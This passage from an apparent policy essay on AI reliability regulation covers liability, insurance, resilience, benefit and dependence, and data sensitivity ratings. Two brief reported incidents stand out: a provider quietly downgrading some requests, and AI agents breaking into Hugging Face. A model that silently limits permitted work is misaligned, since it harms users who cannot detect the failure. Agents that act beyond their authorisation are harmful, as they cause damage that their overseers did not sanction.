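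Deployers can easily notice a visible refusal, but a quiet downgrade is a silent failure for them. In June 2026, Anthropic faced criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model, and it changed course (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that its restrictions left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. Even so, a pharmacy could test one model thoroughly and then get lower-quality answers for some of its orders.

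These objections are serious if minimum safeguards are the only requirement, but few supporters of such safeguards propose that. The RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those in other laws. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. The marketing tool might need little more than the minimum safeguards. The scribe would also need checks on its accuracy, and the pharmacy agent would need a dose check, a log and a practised fallback.

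The minimum safeguards could also do more about ordinary malfunctions without setting a failure rate for every use. They could require the provider to give each version of a model an identifier, warn customers before changing the model, and keep the old version available in case the new one is worse. Only the provider can do these things. These duties would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they would help the clinic and the pharmacy more than most of what the three state laws now require.

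## Liability and repair after harm instead of detailed rules in advance

Legal tiers, numerical limits and minimum safeguards all depend on someone predicting how a system could fail, which is hard even for its developer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A regulator who knew less about the tool than Epic could hardly have written a rule to prevent this.

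The alternative is to write few detailed rules and make those responsible for harm pay for it, fix the fault and warn other users. A pharmacy that has to compensate every patient it injures has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. It can also choose the cheapest effective precaution, such as a better model, a dose check or an extra pharmacist. A company whose system can do little damage would expect to pay little and so spend little on safety, which means requirements would scale with potential harm without anyone assigning tiers. The public would also not lose useful systems to rules against dangers that never materialise.

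### The negligence formula

Courts already have a test for which precautions a company should have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. The judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. Under his test, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P is best read as the reduction in probability.

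Suppose a pharmacy agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a fatal overdose, and a court would value the loss at £2 million. A dose check costs £20,000 a year and lowers the chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.005) × £2,000,000 = £90,000 a year

The pharmacy would be negligent to go without the check. A second pharmacist who reread every order might cost £60,000 a year and lower the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%. That would save only £8,000 a year, so under the formula the pharmacy would not have to hire one.

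In the formula, L is the harm and B is the burden of a precaution, which includes any benefit lost because the precaution slows the agent down. Data sensitivity counts only if a court assigns a monetary value to the exposure of data.

The result depends heavily on the probability, which is hard to estimate for rare failures. If the pharmacy believed the chance of a fatal overdose was 1% instead of 5%, and that the check would still remove nine-tenths of the risk, the check would appear to save £18,000 and would not seem worth buying.

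Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every sensible precaution, so the court does not have to do this calculation. The company still has a reason to buy the dose check and no financial reason to hire the second pharmacist. But it now bears the remaining risk, which gives it a reason to consider whether to use the agent at all.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Existing law can sometimes deal with a faulty chatbot without special rules on AI. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that ruled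 out claims after travel.

Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return flight for C$845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and that its contract terms protected it, but it never gave the tribunal those terms. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the first argument in effect meant that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had acted reasonably in relying on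 it. Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two C$10 slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. The chatbot may not have been generative AI, since Air Canada never told the tribunal how it worked and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally well to a language model. The award is a very weak deterrent, though. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers by the same amount and only Moffatt had sued, the airline would have paid C$812 for about C$650,000 of harm.

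### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will make it easier for people to claim for harm caused by software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems and services that run in the cloud, as a product, and an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

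A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Under the recitals, safety expectations are particularly high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so the standard rises with potential harm. The listed circumstances do not include benefit. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so the provider of an AI scribe could not escape liability just by telling clinicians to check every note.

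Manufacturers also remain responsible for software they control after release. If an update to a pharmacy agent made dose errors more common, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when first sold. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety, including security updates, although the directive does not itself require anyone to provide them. This liability does not cover an owner's failure to install an update.

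Individuals will be able to claim the cost of restoring destroyed or corrupted data, unless they can restore it from a backup for free or they use it even partly for work. Data protection law still covers leaks.

| Failure | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Marketing copy contains a false claim and customers waste money | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A false allergy in clinical notes leads to an injury | Yes, if the scribe was defective |
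| A recording of a consultation leaks | No, not for the leak itself |
| The pharmacy agent orders a fatal dose | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| The pharmacy agent deletes the order history | No, because the pharmacy uses the data professionally |

When a scribe writes a false allergy into a note, the more convincing reading is that the software malfunctioned. The scribe's provider might object that the false allergy is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product, and courts will have to settle this.

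If a defect in the underlying model made the pharmacy agent defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the model's provider or the company that built the agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also liable without fault. A pharmacy that only bought the agent would usually face an ordinary negligence claim instead.

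### Exemptions and national differences

A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This weakens the main argument for liability. Regulators may be unable to foresee a failure, but if nobody else could have foreseen it either, the victim may get nothing.

The exemption is narrower than it first appears because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. For example, once researchers published evidence that language models confuse certain drug names, a provider that still controlled its agent could hardly claim ignorance.

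Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a statement from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

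National laws will also differ. Finland will not allow the exemption for undiscoverable defects. The directive helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", which could make this help easier to get. Products that reached the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, but a substantial update could bring an old system under the new ones.

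The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

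### Harm that money cannot repair or nobody can prove

Compensation cannot bring back a patient or make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Supporters of liability can reply that its main purpose is to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay £2 million for a death has good reason to install a dose check before anyone dies.

This only works if the company expects to pay enough. The directive lets national law determine how compensation is calculated, and doesn't provide compensation for a breach of privacy alone. Even if awards are generous, a pharmacy may underestimate the risk, and the courts will usually correct its mistake only after someone has been hurt. A rule requiring a dose check in every such agent could also protect the first patient.

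Proving what caused the harm can also be difficult. A wrong dose might come from the model, the database, a hidden instruction in a message or a pharmacist's typing error. The model may answer differently when an expert repeats the request. Even the software's version may be unknown, as in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

Under the Product Liability Directive, if a patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. Where proof is excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

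But these measures help only people who suspect that software harmed them. Someone who went without aspirin because of a wrongly recorded allergy may never find out. If only one in five fatal overdoses led to a successful claim, the pharmacy's expected saving from the dose check would fall from £90,000 to £18,000, less than the check costs.

Some advance rules would therefore make liability more effective. Courts could trace a wrong dose more easily if the law required logs and version identifiers. Under the directive, courts also presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Article 15 of the AI Act could eventually serve as such a rule, but its requirements are too vague to make breaches easy to prove.

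### Insurance for companies that cannot pay

A small company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If the pharmacy agent's supplier were liable but had only £300,000 in assets, it could lose no more than that. The dose check would reduce its expected losses by only £13,500 a year, so it would save money by leaving the check out. If a patient died, the family could be £1.7 million short.

The family might recover the rest from a larger company further up the supply chain, if that company's model was also defective. The directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. But a scheme that charged all companies the same would give them little reason to take precautions.

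Insurance can do better if the premium depends on the risk. An insurer could refuse to cover the agent if it has no dose check, or charge less if it has a tested fallback. Insurers also see claims from many customers, so they may notice a pattern that no single pharmacy could.

Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A pharmacy might discover such an exclusion only when it makes a claim.

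Insurers are cautious partly because a single model can cause losses for many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, so the insurer has to assess performance before setting the terms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes independent testing and requirements on security, reliability and data protection.

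These policies turn a vague duty of care into specific tests, much as supporters of liability hope. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and few claims have involved AI agents. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers, which would cover the harm caused by most companies that cannot pay for it themselves. However, if insurers refused to cover pharmacy agents, the requirement would effectively ban them.

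### Users who cannot judge reliability

Supporters of legal tiers point out that patients cannot choose or test their clinic's scribe. The clinic may have seen little more than a demonstration, so it may buy the cheaper product.

Liability can correct this without requiring users to become experts. If the cheaper scribe injures more people, its provider pays more in damages and has to improve it or raise its price. The Product Liability Directive makes liability harder to evade by prohibiting contract terms and national caps that limit what a manufacturer owes injured individuals.

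Businesses have much less protection, because the directive compensates only people. If a scribe's failure cost a clinic a week's income, the clinic would have to rely on its contract, which the provider probably wrote. ActuIA reports that clients bear the losses caused by JPMorgan's AI agent. The directive would not help even an individual client, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

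### Societal resilience

Liability also depends on finding someone to sue. If an anonymous hacker uses a freely available model to shut down a hospital, the hospital may have no one to recover its losses from, and it still needs to treat its patients.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the "most neglected component" of defences against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely mainly on making models safe or restricting access.

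In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned with the resilience of society as a whole, not just of a single AI system. They recommend helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own defences against cyberattacks, and paying experts to report weaknesses. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological material to guard against biological attacks. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

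Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders responded with safer software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. The example is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. Software is also easier to repair than many of the things AI could damage, since hospital files can be restored from a backup while a fatal dose given to a patient is irreversible.

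They think governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few AI companies is simpler. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, likewise warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it is developing the ability to guard against the risks.

Liability makes the party responsible for harm pay for it, while societal resilience prepares potential victims, whoever causes the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies. But hospitals, pharmacies and taxpayers then pay for protection against risks that those companies help create, and the companies have no new reason to make their models safer.

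The two approaches work better together. In the negligence formula, robustness mainly lowers P, the probability of harm, while resilience lowers L, the loss. If a pharmacy can stop its agent and reverse a night's orders before any medicine leaves the building, patients are safe and have little to sue over. A court could also find the pharmacy negligent for lacking a cheap log or a practised fallback, which would give the pharmacy a financial reason to prepare.

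## Whether a larger benefit lowers or raises the requirement

A larger benefit can justify accepting more errors from an AI system, but it can also make an outage more harmful. Two managers who agree that an AI scribe is very useful to their clinic could therefore disagree about how reliable it has to be, and both be right. One accepts an occasional mistake in the notes because the scribe gives doctors more time with patients. The other says the provider must keep the scribe running because the clinic now relies on it all day.

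### Accepting risk in return for benefit

Doctors prescribe drugs with serious side effects when the disease is worse than the side effects, and the law on medical devices is based on the same reasoning. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, a device may carry risks if they are acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and compatible with a high level of protection. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

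Benefit can therefore excuse only the risk that remains after sensible precautions. Suppose a pharmacy agent prevents 12 serious harms a year by closing gaps in patients' treatment, and causes two by entering wrong doses. The agent prevents more harm than it causes, but if a cheap dose check would prevent one of those two harms, the 12 don't justify leaving out the check.

The pharmacy should also compare the agent with the best realistic alternative. If a simple reminder service would prevent 11 harms and cause none, the agent is the worse choice, even though it does far more good than harm.

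The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, set a stricter requirement in its principles for generative AI, which ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) introduces. BigDATAwire (2023) reports that the ACM would allow a high-risk system to operate only if it has adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop", and there is a clear consensus among stakeholders that its benefits will substantially outweigh its potential harms. Under this principle, benefits that only slightly outweigh the harms are not enough, and the provider can't make that judgment alone. Even a very useful system still needs the safeguards.

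Benefit has a much smaller role in the EU AI Act. In *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, Prainsack and Forgó object that a law that examines only risk could hold back applications whose value to the public exceeds their risks. They don't oppose regulation in general, and argue that clear rules help companies by making the law predictable.

The technology industry emphasizes cost more. CCIA, a trade association, has promoted a study in which Martin Ebers warns of overregulation and attributes many of the Act's provisions to rushed political compromises rather than thorough analysis of risks and benefits. Technology companies would save money if fewer systems counted as high-risk, so CCIA has an interest in the criticism, though that doesn't make it wrong.

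The critics are mostly right that the Act sorts systems into tiers without weighing their benefits. One exception is that the European Commission must consider how large and how likely the benefit is when it adds a use to the high-risk list. Benefit could also affect which remaining risks count as "acceptable". *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through the principles of precaution and proportionality, which might leave room for considering benefit. But the article proposes adjusting robustness requirements to how severe and uncertain the risks are, not to how useful the system is.

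A good reason to keep benefit out of the tiers is that every provider will say its product is beneficial, so a tier that became more lenient as the claimed benefit grew would reward exaggeration. It makes more sense to consider benefit later, when someone has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

### When benefit becomes dependence

A clinic can measure the benefit of its AI scribe by comparing a normal day now with one before it bought the scribe. To measure its dependence, it should compare a day when the scribe is down with a normal day before the purchase. If the doctors can still type notes as quickly as they used to, the clinic has benefited without becoming dependent. If it has filled the saved time with appointments and hired doctors who have never written a full note, an outage will leave it worse off than if it had never bought the scribe.

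Suppose the scribe saves an hour of work on each day it runs, and each day it is down costs the clinic two hours more than a normal day used to. If *u* is the share of days when it is down, the average saving in hours per day is

(1 − *u*) × 1 − *u* × 2 = 1 − 3*u*

The clinic benefits on average unless the scribe is down more than one day in three, so by that measure its dependence on the scribe hardly matters. But an outage harms everyone who needs the service that day, and a patient who goes without insulin gains nothing from the time the pharmacy saved last week. The requirement to keep a service running should therefore depend on how bad an outage would be, which is only loosely related to the average benefit.

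Both effects of benefit apply to clinical notes. A clinic could reasonably accept clumsy wording in return for more time with patients, and also insist that the provider restore the scribe within an hour of an outage. It should be much less willing to accept false allergy entries, because the saved time would rarely make up for a serious injury. Neither effect matters much for marketing copy, since an employee can correct a draft or write one.

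The two requirements can conflict. A provider under pressure to avoid outages might let a scribe keep drafting from a recording with gaps, although stopping is usually safer and the doctor can type the notes instead. A pharmacy agent that stops may delay urgent medicines, so the pharmacy needs a fallback that makes stopping safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider resilience an important strategy where some failures are acceptable, especially for new technologies that people are still learning to use. They don't think it applies directly where failures are irreversible or otherwise too serious to allow. So fast recovery can't substitute for preventing a fatal dose, however useful the pharmacy agent is.

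### The studies of AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the best evidence of benefit in a high-stakes setting comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the patient's record while the clinical officer fills it in. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a safety-critical one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but still makes every decision.

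*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half its clinicians to receive the tool's alerts, while the tool ran without showing alerts to the rest. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. After an introductory month, clinicians who received alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

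AI Consult helped, but clinicians who used it still made many mistakes, which those percentages alone don't show. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that about 57% of visits had a treatment error without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the shares were about 35% and 29%.

These figures warrant caution. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. The physicians also judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

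Korom and colleagues did not find a clear improvement in patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI Consult, but plausible values ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts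 rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher when clinicians had the tool.

The results of two studies of the tool are closer than their headlines suggest. Both studies found better decisions on paper, and neither found a clear improvement in patients' health. *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) presents their results as different.

AI Consult could still have a rare but large benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. For the same reason, their trial can't rule out rare, serious harm caused by the tool.

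Experts who reviewed 1,000 red-alert responses judged 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. A clinic might tolerate that rate if clinicians can reject the advice, but it would be far too high for an agent that acted on its own advice. However, the experts also thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, so a human in the loop may provide less protection than the ACM's principle assumes.

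AI Consult also shows how much a tool's benefit can depend on its speed and availability. During the introductory month, responses slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once, and the advice often came too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time under three seconds. Also during the introductory month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts, which recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. Clinicians could not reliably see red alerts at that point, a problem that a test of the model's advice alone would not have revealed. It is unclear whether the infant's clinician saw these alerts.

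### Whether people lose the skill to work unaided

An outage does more damage if people have become worse at doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to highlight possible growths on a video of the bowel. The evidence is only indirect for scribes and agents, because the colonoscopy tools are not generative AI.

In a 2025 retrospective study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors had performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after those centres began using it routinely. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unaided procedures before and 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for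 the fall.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because something else may have changed at the same time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as a source of hypotheses to test.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after were about the same. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

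The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among those doctors. However, most of them performed only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, and years of routine use could have a greater effect.

There is less evidence on generative AI. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised, only the Polish study covered whether clinicians kept their skills. Korom and colleagues found signs of learning instead. The share of visits in which one of AI Consult's first responses was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. The researchers did not remove the tool to see whether the improvement would last, however, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills.

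A tool's design probably affects how dependent its users become. AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, so the clinician still practises making the decision. A scribe writes the first draft, which gives its users less practice. A clinic could find out how dependent it has become by switching the scribe off for one morning a month and comparing the notes and waiting times with those from before it had the scribe.

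### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a system in ways that performance tests would not reveal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, even though it considered GPT-5 the better model.

These users needed advance notice and time to adjust. A stricter limit on outages would not have helped them, because ChatGPT was working normally. A business that has written its instructions and checks around one model needs the same notice and time, so availability requirements should also cover planned withdrawals.

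The protests showed that some people depended on GPT-4o, but not that they benefited from it. If regulators treated dependence as proof of benefit, a provider could get more lenient treatment by making its product harder to give up. Dependence is a reason to require providers to withdraw a system carefully, whether or not the system was beneficial.

### Who benefits, and when a benefit should count

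The European Union's rule on medical devices weighs risk against benefits to the patient, which excludes many of the benefits that providers advertise. The 16 minutes a day that AI scribes saved at five US hospitals benefited clinicians first. Patients gain if clinicians use that time to give better care, but any harm from a false allergy in the record falls on the patient.

Prainsack and Forgó want regulators to consider which groups benefit from a technology and at whose cost. They favour data solidarity, an approach that treats a use of data as having high public value if it clearly benefits the public and poses only minimal risk of substantial, undue harm to any person or group. By that standard, a small saving for thousands of clinicians would not make up for grave harm to a few patients.

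With marketing copy, the company that benefits also bears most of the risk, so it can weigh the two itself. The pharmacy agent is harder to judge because patients who might otherwise miss a refill gain the most from it, while patients whose drugs have a narrow margin between a safe and a dangerous dose bear much of the risk. The pharmacy could restrict the agent to simple refills of safer drugs, which might preserve most of the benefit and remove much of the danger.

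Providers often support their claims with tests of the model alone, which can greatly overstate the benefit. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning by itself. Physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. A regulator that relied on the 92% would have accepted extra risk for little or no benefit.

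Patient satisfaction can also be misleading. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A provider could therefore report satisfied patients while its system encouraged unnecessary prescriptions.

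Nobody can fully measure a benefit before people use the system, so a rule that ignored all unproven benefits might keep useful systems from ever being used. Penda started small, reviewing 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult. It then gave the new version to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. A pharmacy could let its agent propose changes for a month without carrying them out, then compare the proposals with what the pharmacists did.

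A plausible claim of benefit justifies a closely supervised trial like this, but not a higher tolerance for errors in ordinary use. Tolerating more errors should wait until someone other than the provider has measured the benefit to the people who bear the risk. Like evidence of reliability, that measurement applies only to the version of the model tested, as Agweyu and colleagues note of their own results.

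## How much the sensitivity of data should count

If a clinic based the requirements for its AI scribe only on the danger of a wrong note, they would do little to stop the scribe from sending the recording of a consultation to a stranger. How much more the clinic should do depends on whether data sensitivity is a separate factor or just one of the things that make a failure harmful.

### Why a leak is different from a loss

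The main argument for counting sensitivity separately is that nobody can undo a disclosure. If a pharmacy agent deletes the order history, staff can restore it from a backup, but a backup doesn't help if the agent emails the history to the wrong address, because the problem is that someone else now has a copy.

The usual formula for risk can be extended to show this. If *r* is the share of the harm that recovery prevents, then

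remaining risk = probability × severity × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the pharmacy has a 1% chance each year of losing its order history and a 1% chance of leaking it, and either would do £500,000 of harm if nobody responded. A good backup prevents 95% of the harm from a loss, which cuts the expected harm from £5,000 a year to £250. If no response can reduce the harm from a leak, the expected harm from leaks stays at £5,000 a year. To bring that down to £250 as well, the pharmacy would have to make leaks twenty times rarer, or about one every 2,000 years.

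One objection is that a fatal dose is irreversible too, so the requirements should depend on whether a harm can be repaired, not whether it involves data. Leaks also vary in how permanent they are. A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, and an advertising plan stops being secret when the product launches, but an HIV diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of a patient's life. In the formula, *r* is high for the card number and close to zero for the diagnosis.

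A leak is one kind of harm among several, but it is worth rating separately because it needs different safeguards. Encryption can help prevent a leak, for example, but catching a wrong dose takes a dose check. Sensitive data should therefore bring stricter limits on who can see the data and how long anyone keeps them, but not stricter accuracy requirements. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record sessions, which worries some patients and practitioners. A therapist's AI scribe probably needs tighter limits on access than a dentist's, even if a mistake in the therapist's notes would do less damage than a missed allergy in the dentist's.

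### FIPS 199 and the highest rating

The US government has scaled security by data for more than twenty years. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199, federal agencies rate each type of information they hold against three objectives:

- Confidentiality: only authorised people can see the information.
- Integrity: nobody improperly changes or destroys it.
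- Availability: people can get it when they need it.

The rating for each objective depends on how much harm a failure would cause. It is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious but would not include death or life-threatening injury, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic, which includes death. Loss of privacy counts as a harm to individuals.

A private clinic could use the standard, though it does not have to. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) suggests starting ratings for many types of information. For the delivery of health care, which includes clinical documentation, the ratings are low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. Integrity is high because a wrong record can kill a patient. Availability is low because most care can wait a little,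 but the guide suggests raising it where delays could threaten lives.

The low rating for confidentiality is surprising for medical records. Stine and colleagues chose it because a leak usually wouldn't do much to hinder the agency in delivering care. They accept that privacy-protected medical records may need a moderate rating, and a clinic that also considered the harm to its patients would choose at least that. It might choose a high rating if a leak could get someone killed, for example by revealing where a patient was hiding from a violent partner.

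An AI scribe's ratings might look like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | Moderate | High | Low |
| Recordings | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Staff rota | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Low |

The last row gives the highest rating in each column, which NIST calls the "high water mark". A clinic therefore can't lower its rating by storing a few sensitive recordings among thousands of harmless files. The rating depends on the data in the system rather than the product description. If the marketing company loaded a list of patients into its copywriting tool, the tool's confidentiality rating would rise even though it only wrote advertisements.

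A second standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), then uses the highest rating in the last row. One high rating makes the whole system "high-impact", so the clinic would have to start from the strictest of three sets of security controls. NIST uses the highest rating because the objectives depend on one another. For example, a hacker who steals a doctor's password to read the notes can usually change them too.

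This second step discards most of the information about sensitivity. The scribe is high-impact because of its integrity rating, as the pharmacy agent would be, and would remain so whether its recordings were trivial or intimate. The clinic would also start with strict controls for outages, even though its doctors can type their own notes for a day. NIST allows an organisation to tailor the controls, so the clinic might get an exception, but it would do better to keep the three ratings separate and choose safeguards for each.

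The security objectives also depend on each other less in malfunctions than in attacks. An AI scribe that adds a nonexistent aspirin allergy to a patient's record has damaged the record without exposing any data. This may not even count as a loss of integrity, which FIPS 199 defines as unauthorised modification or destruction, because the clinic authorised the scribe to write the note.

NIST has since moved towards treating privacy separately. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* adds a set of privacy controls that applies regardless of a system's impact level. Its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, also proposes taking better account of privacy when organisations categorise their systems.

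### Article 32 of the GDPR

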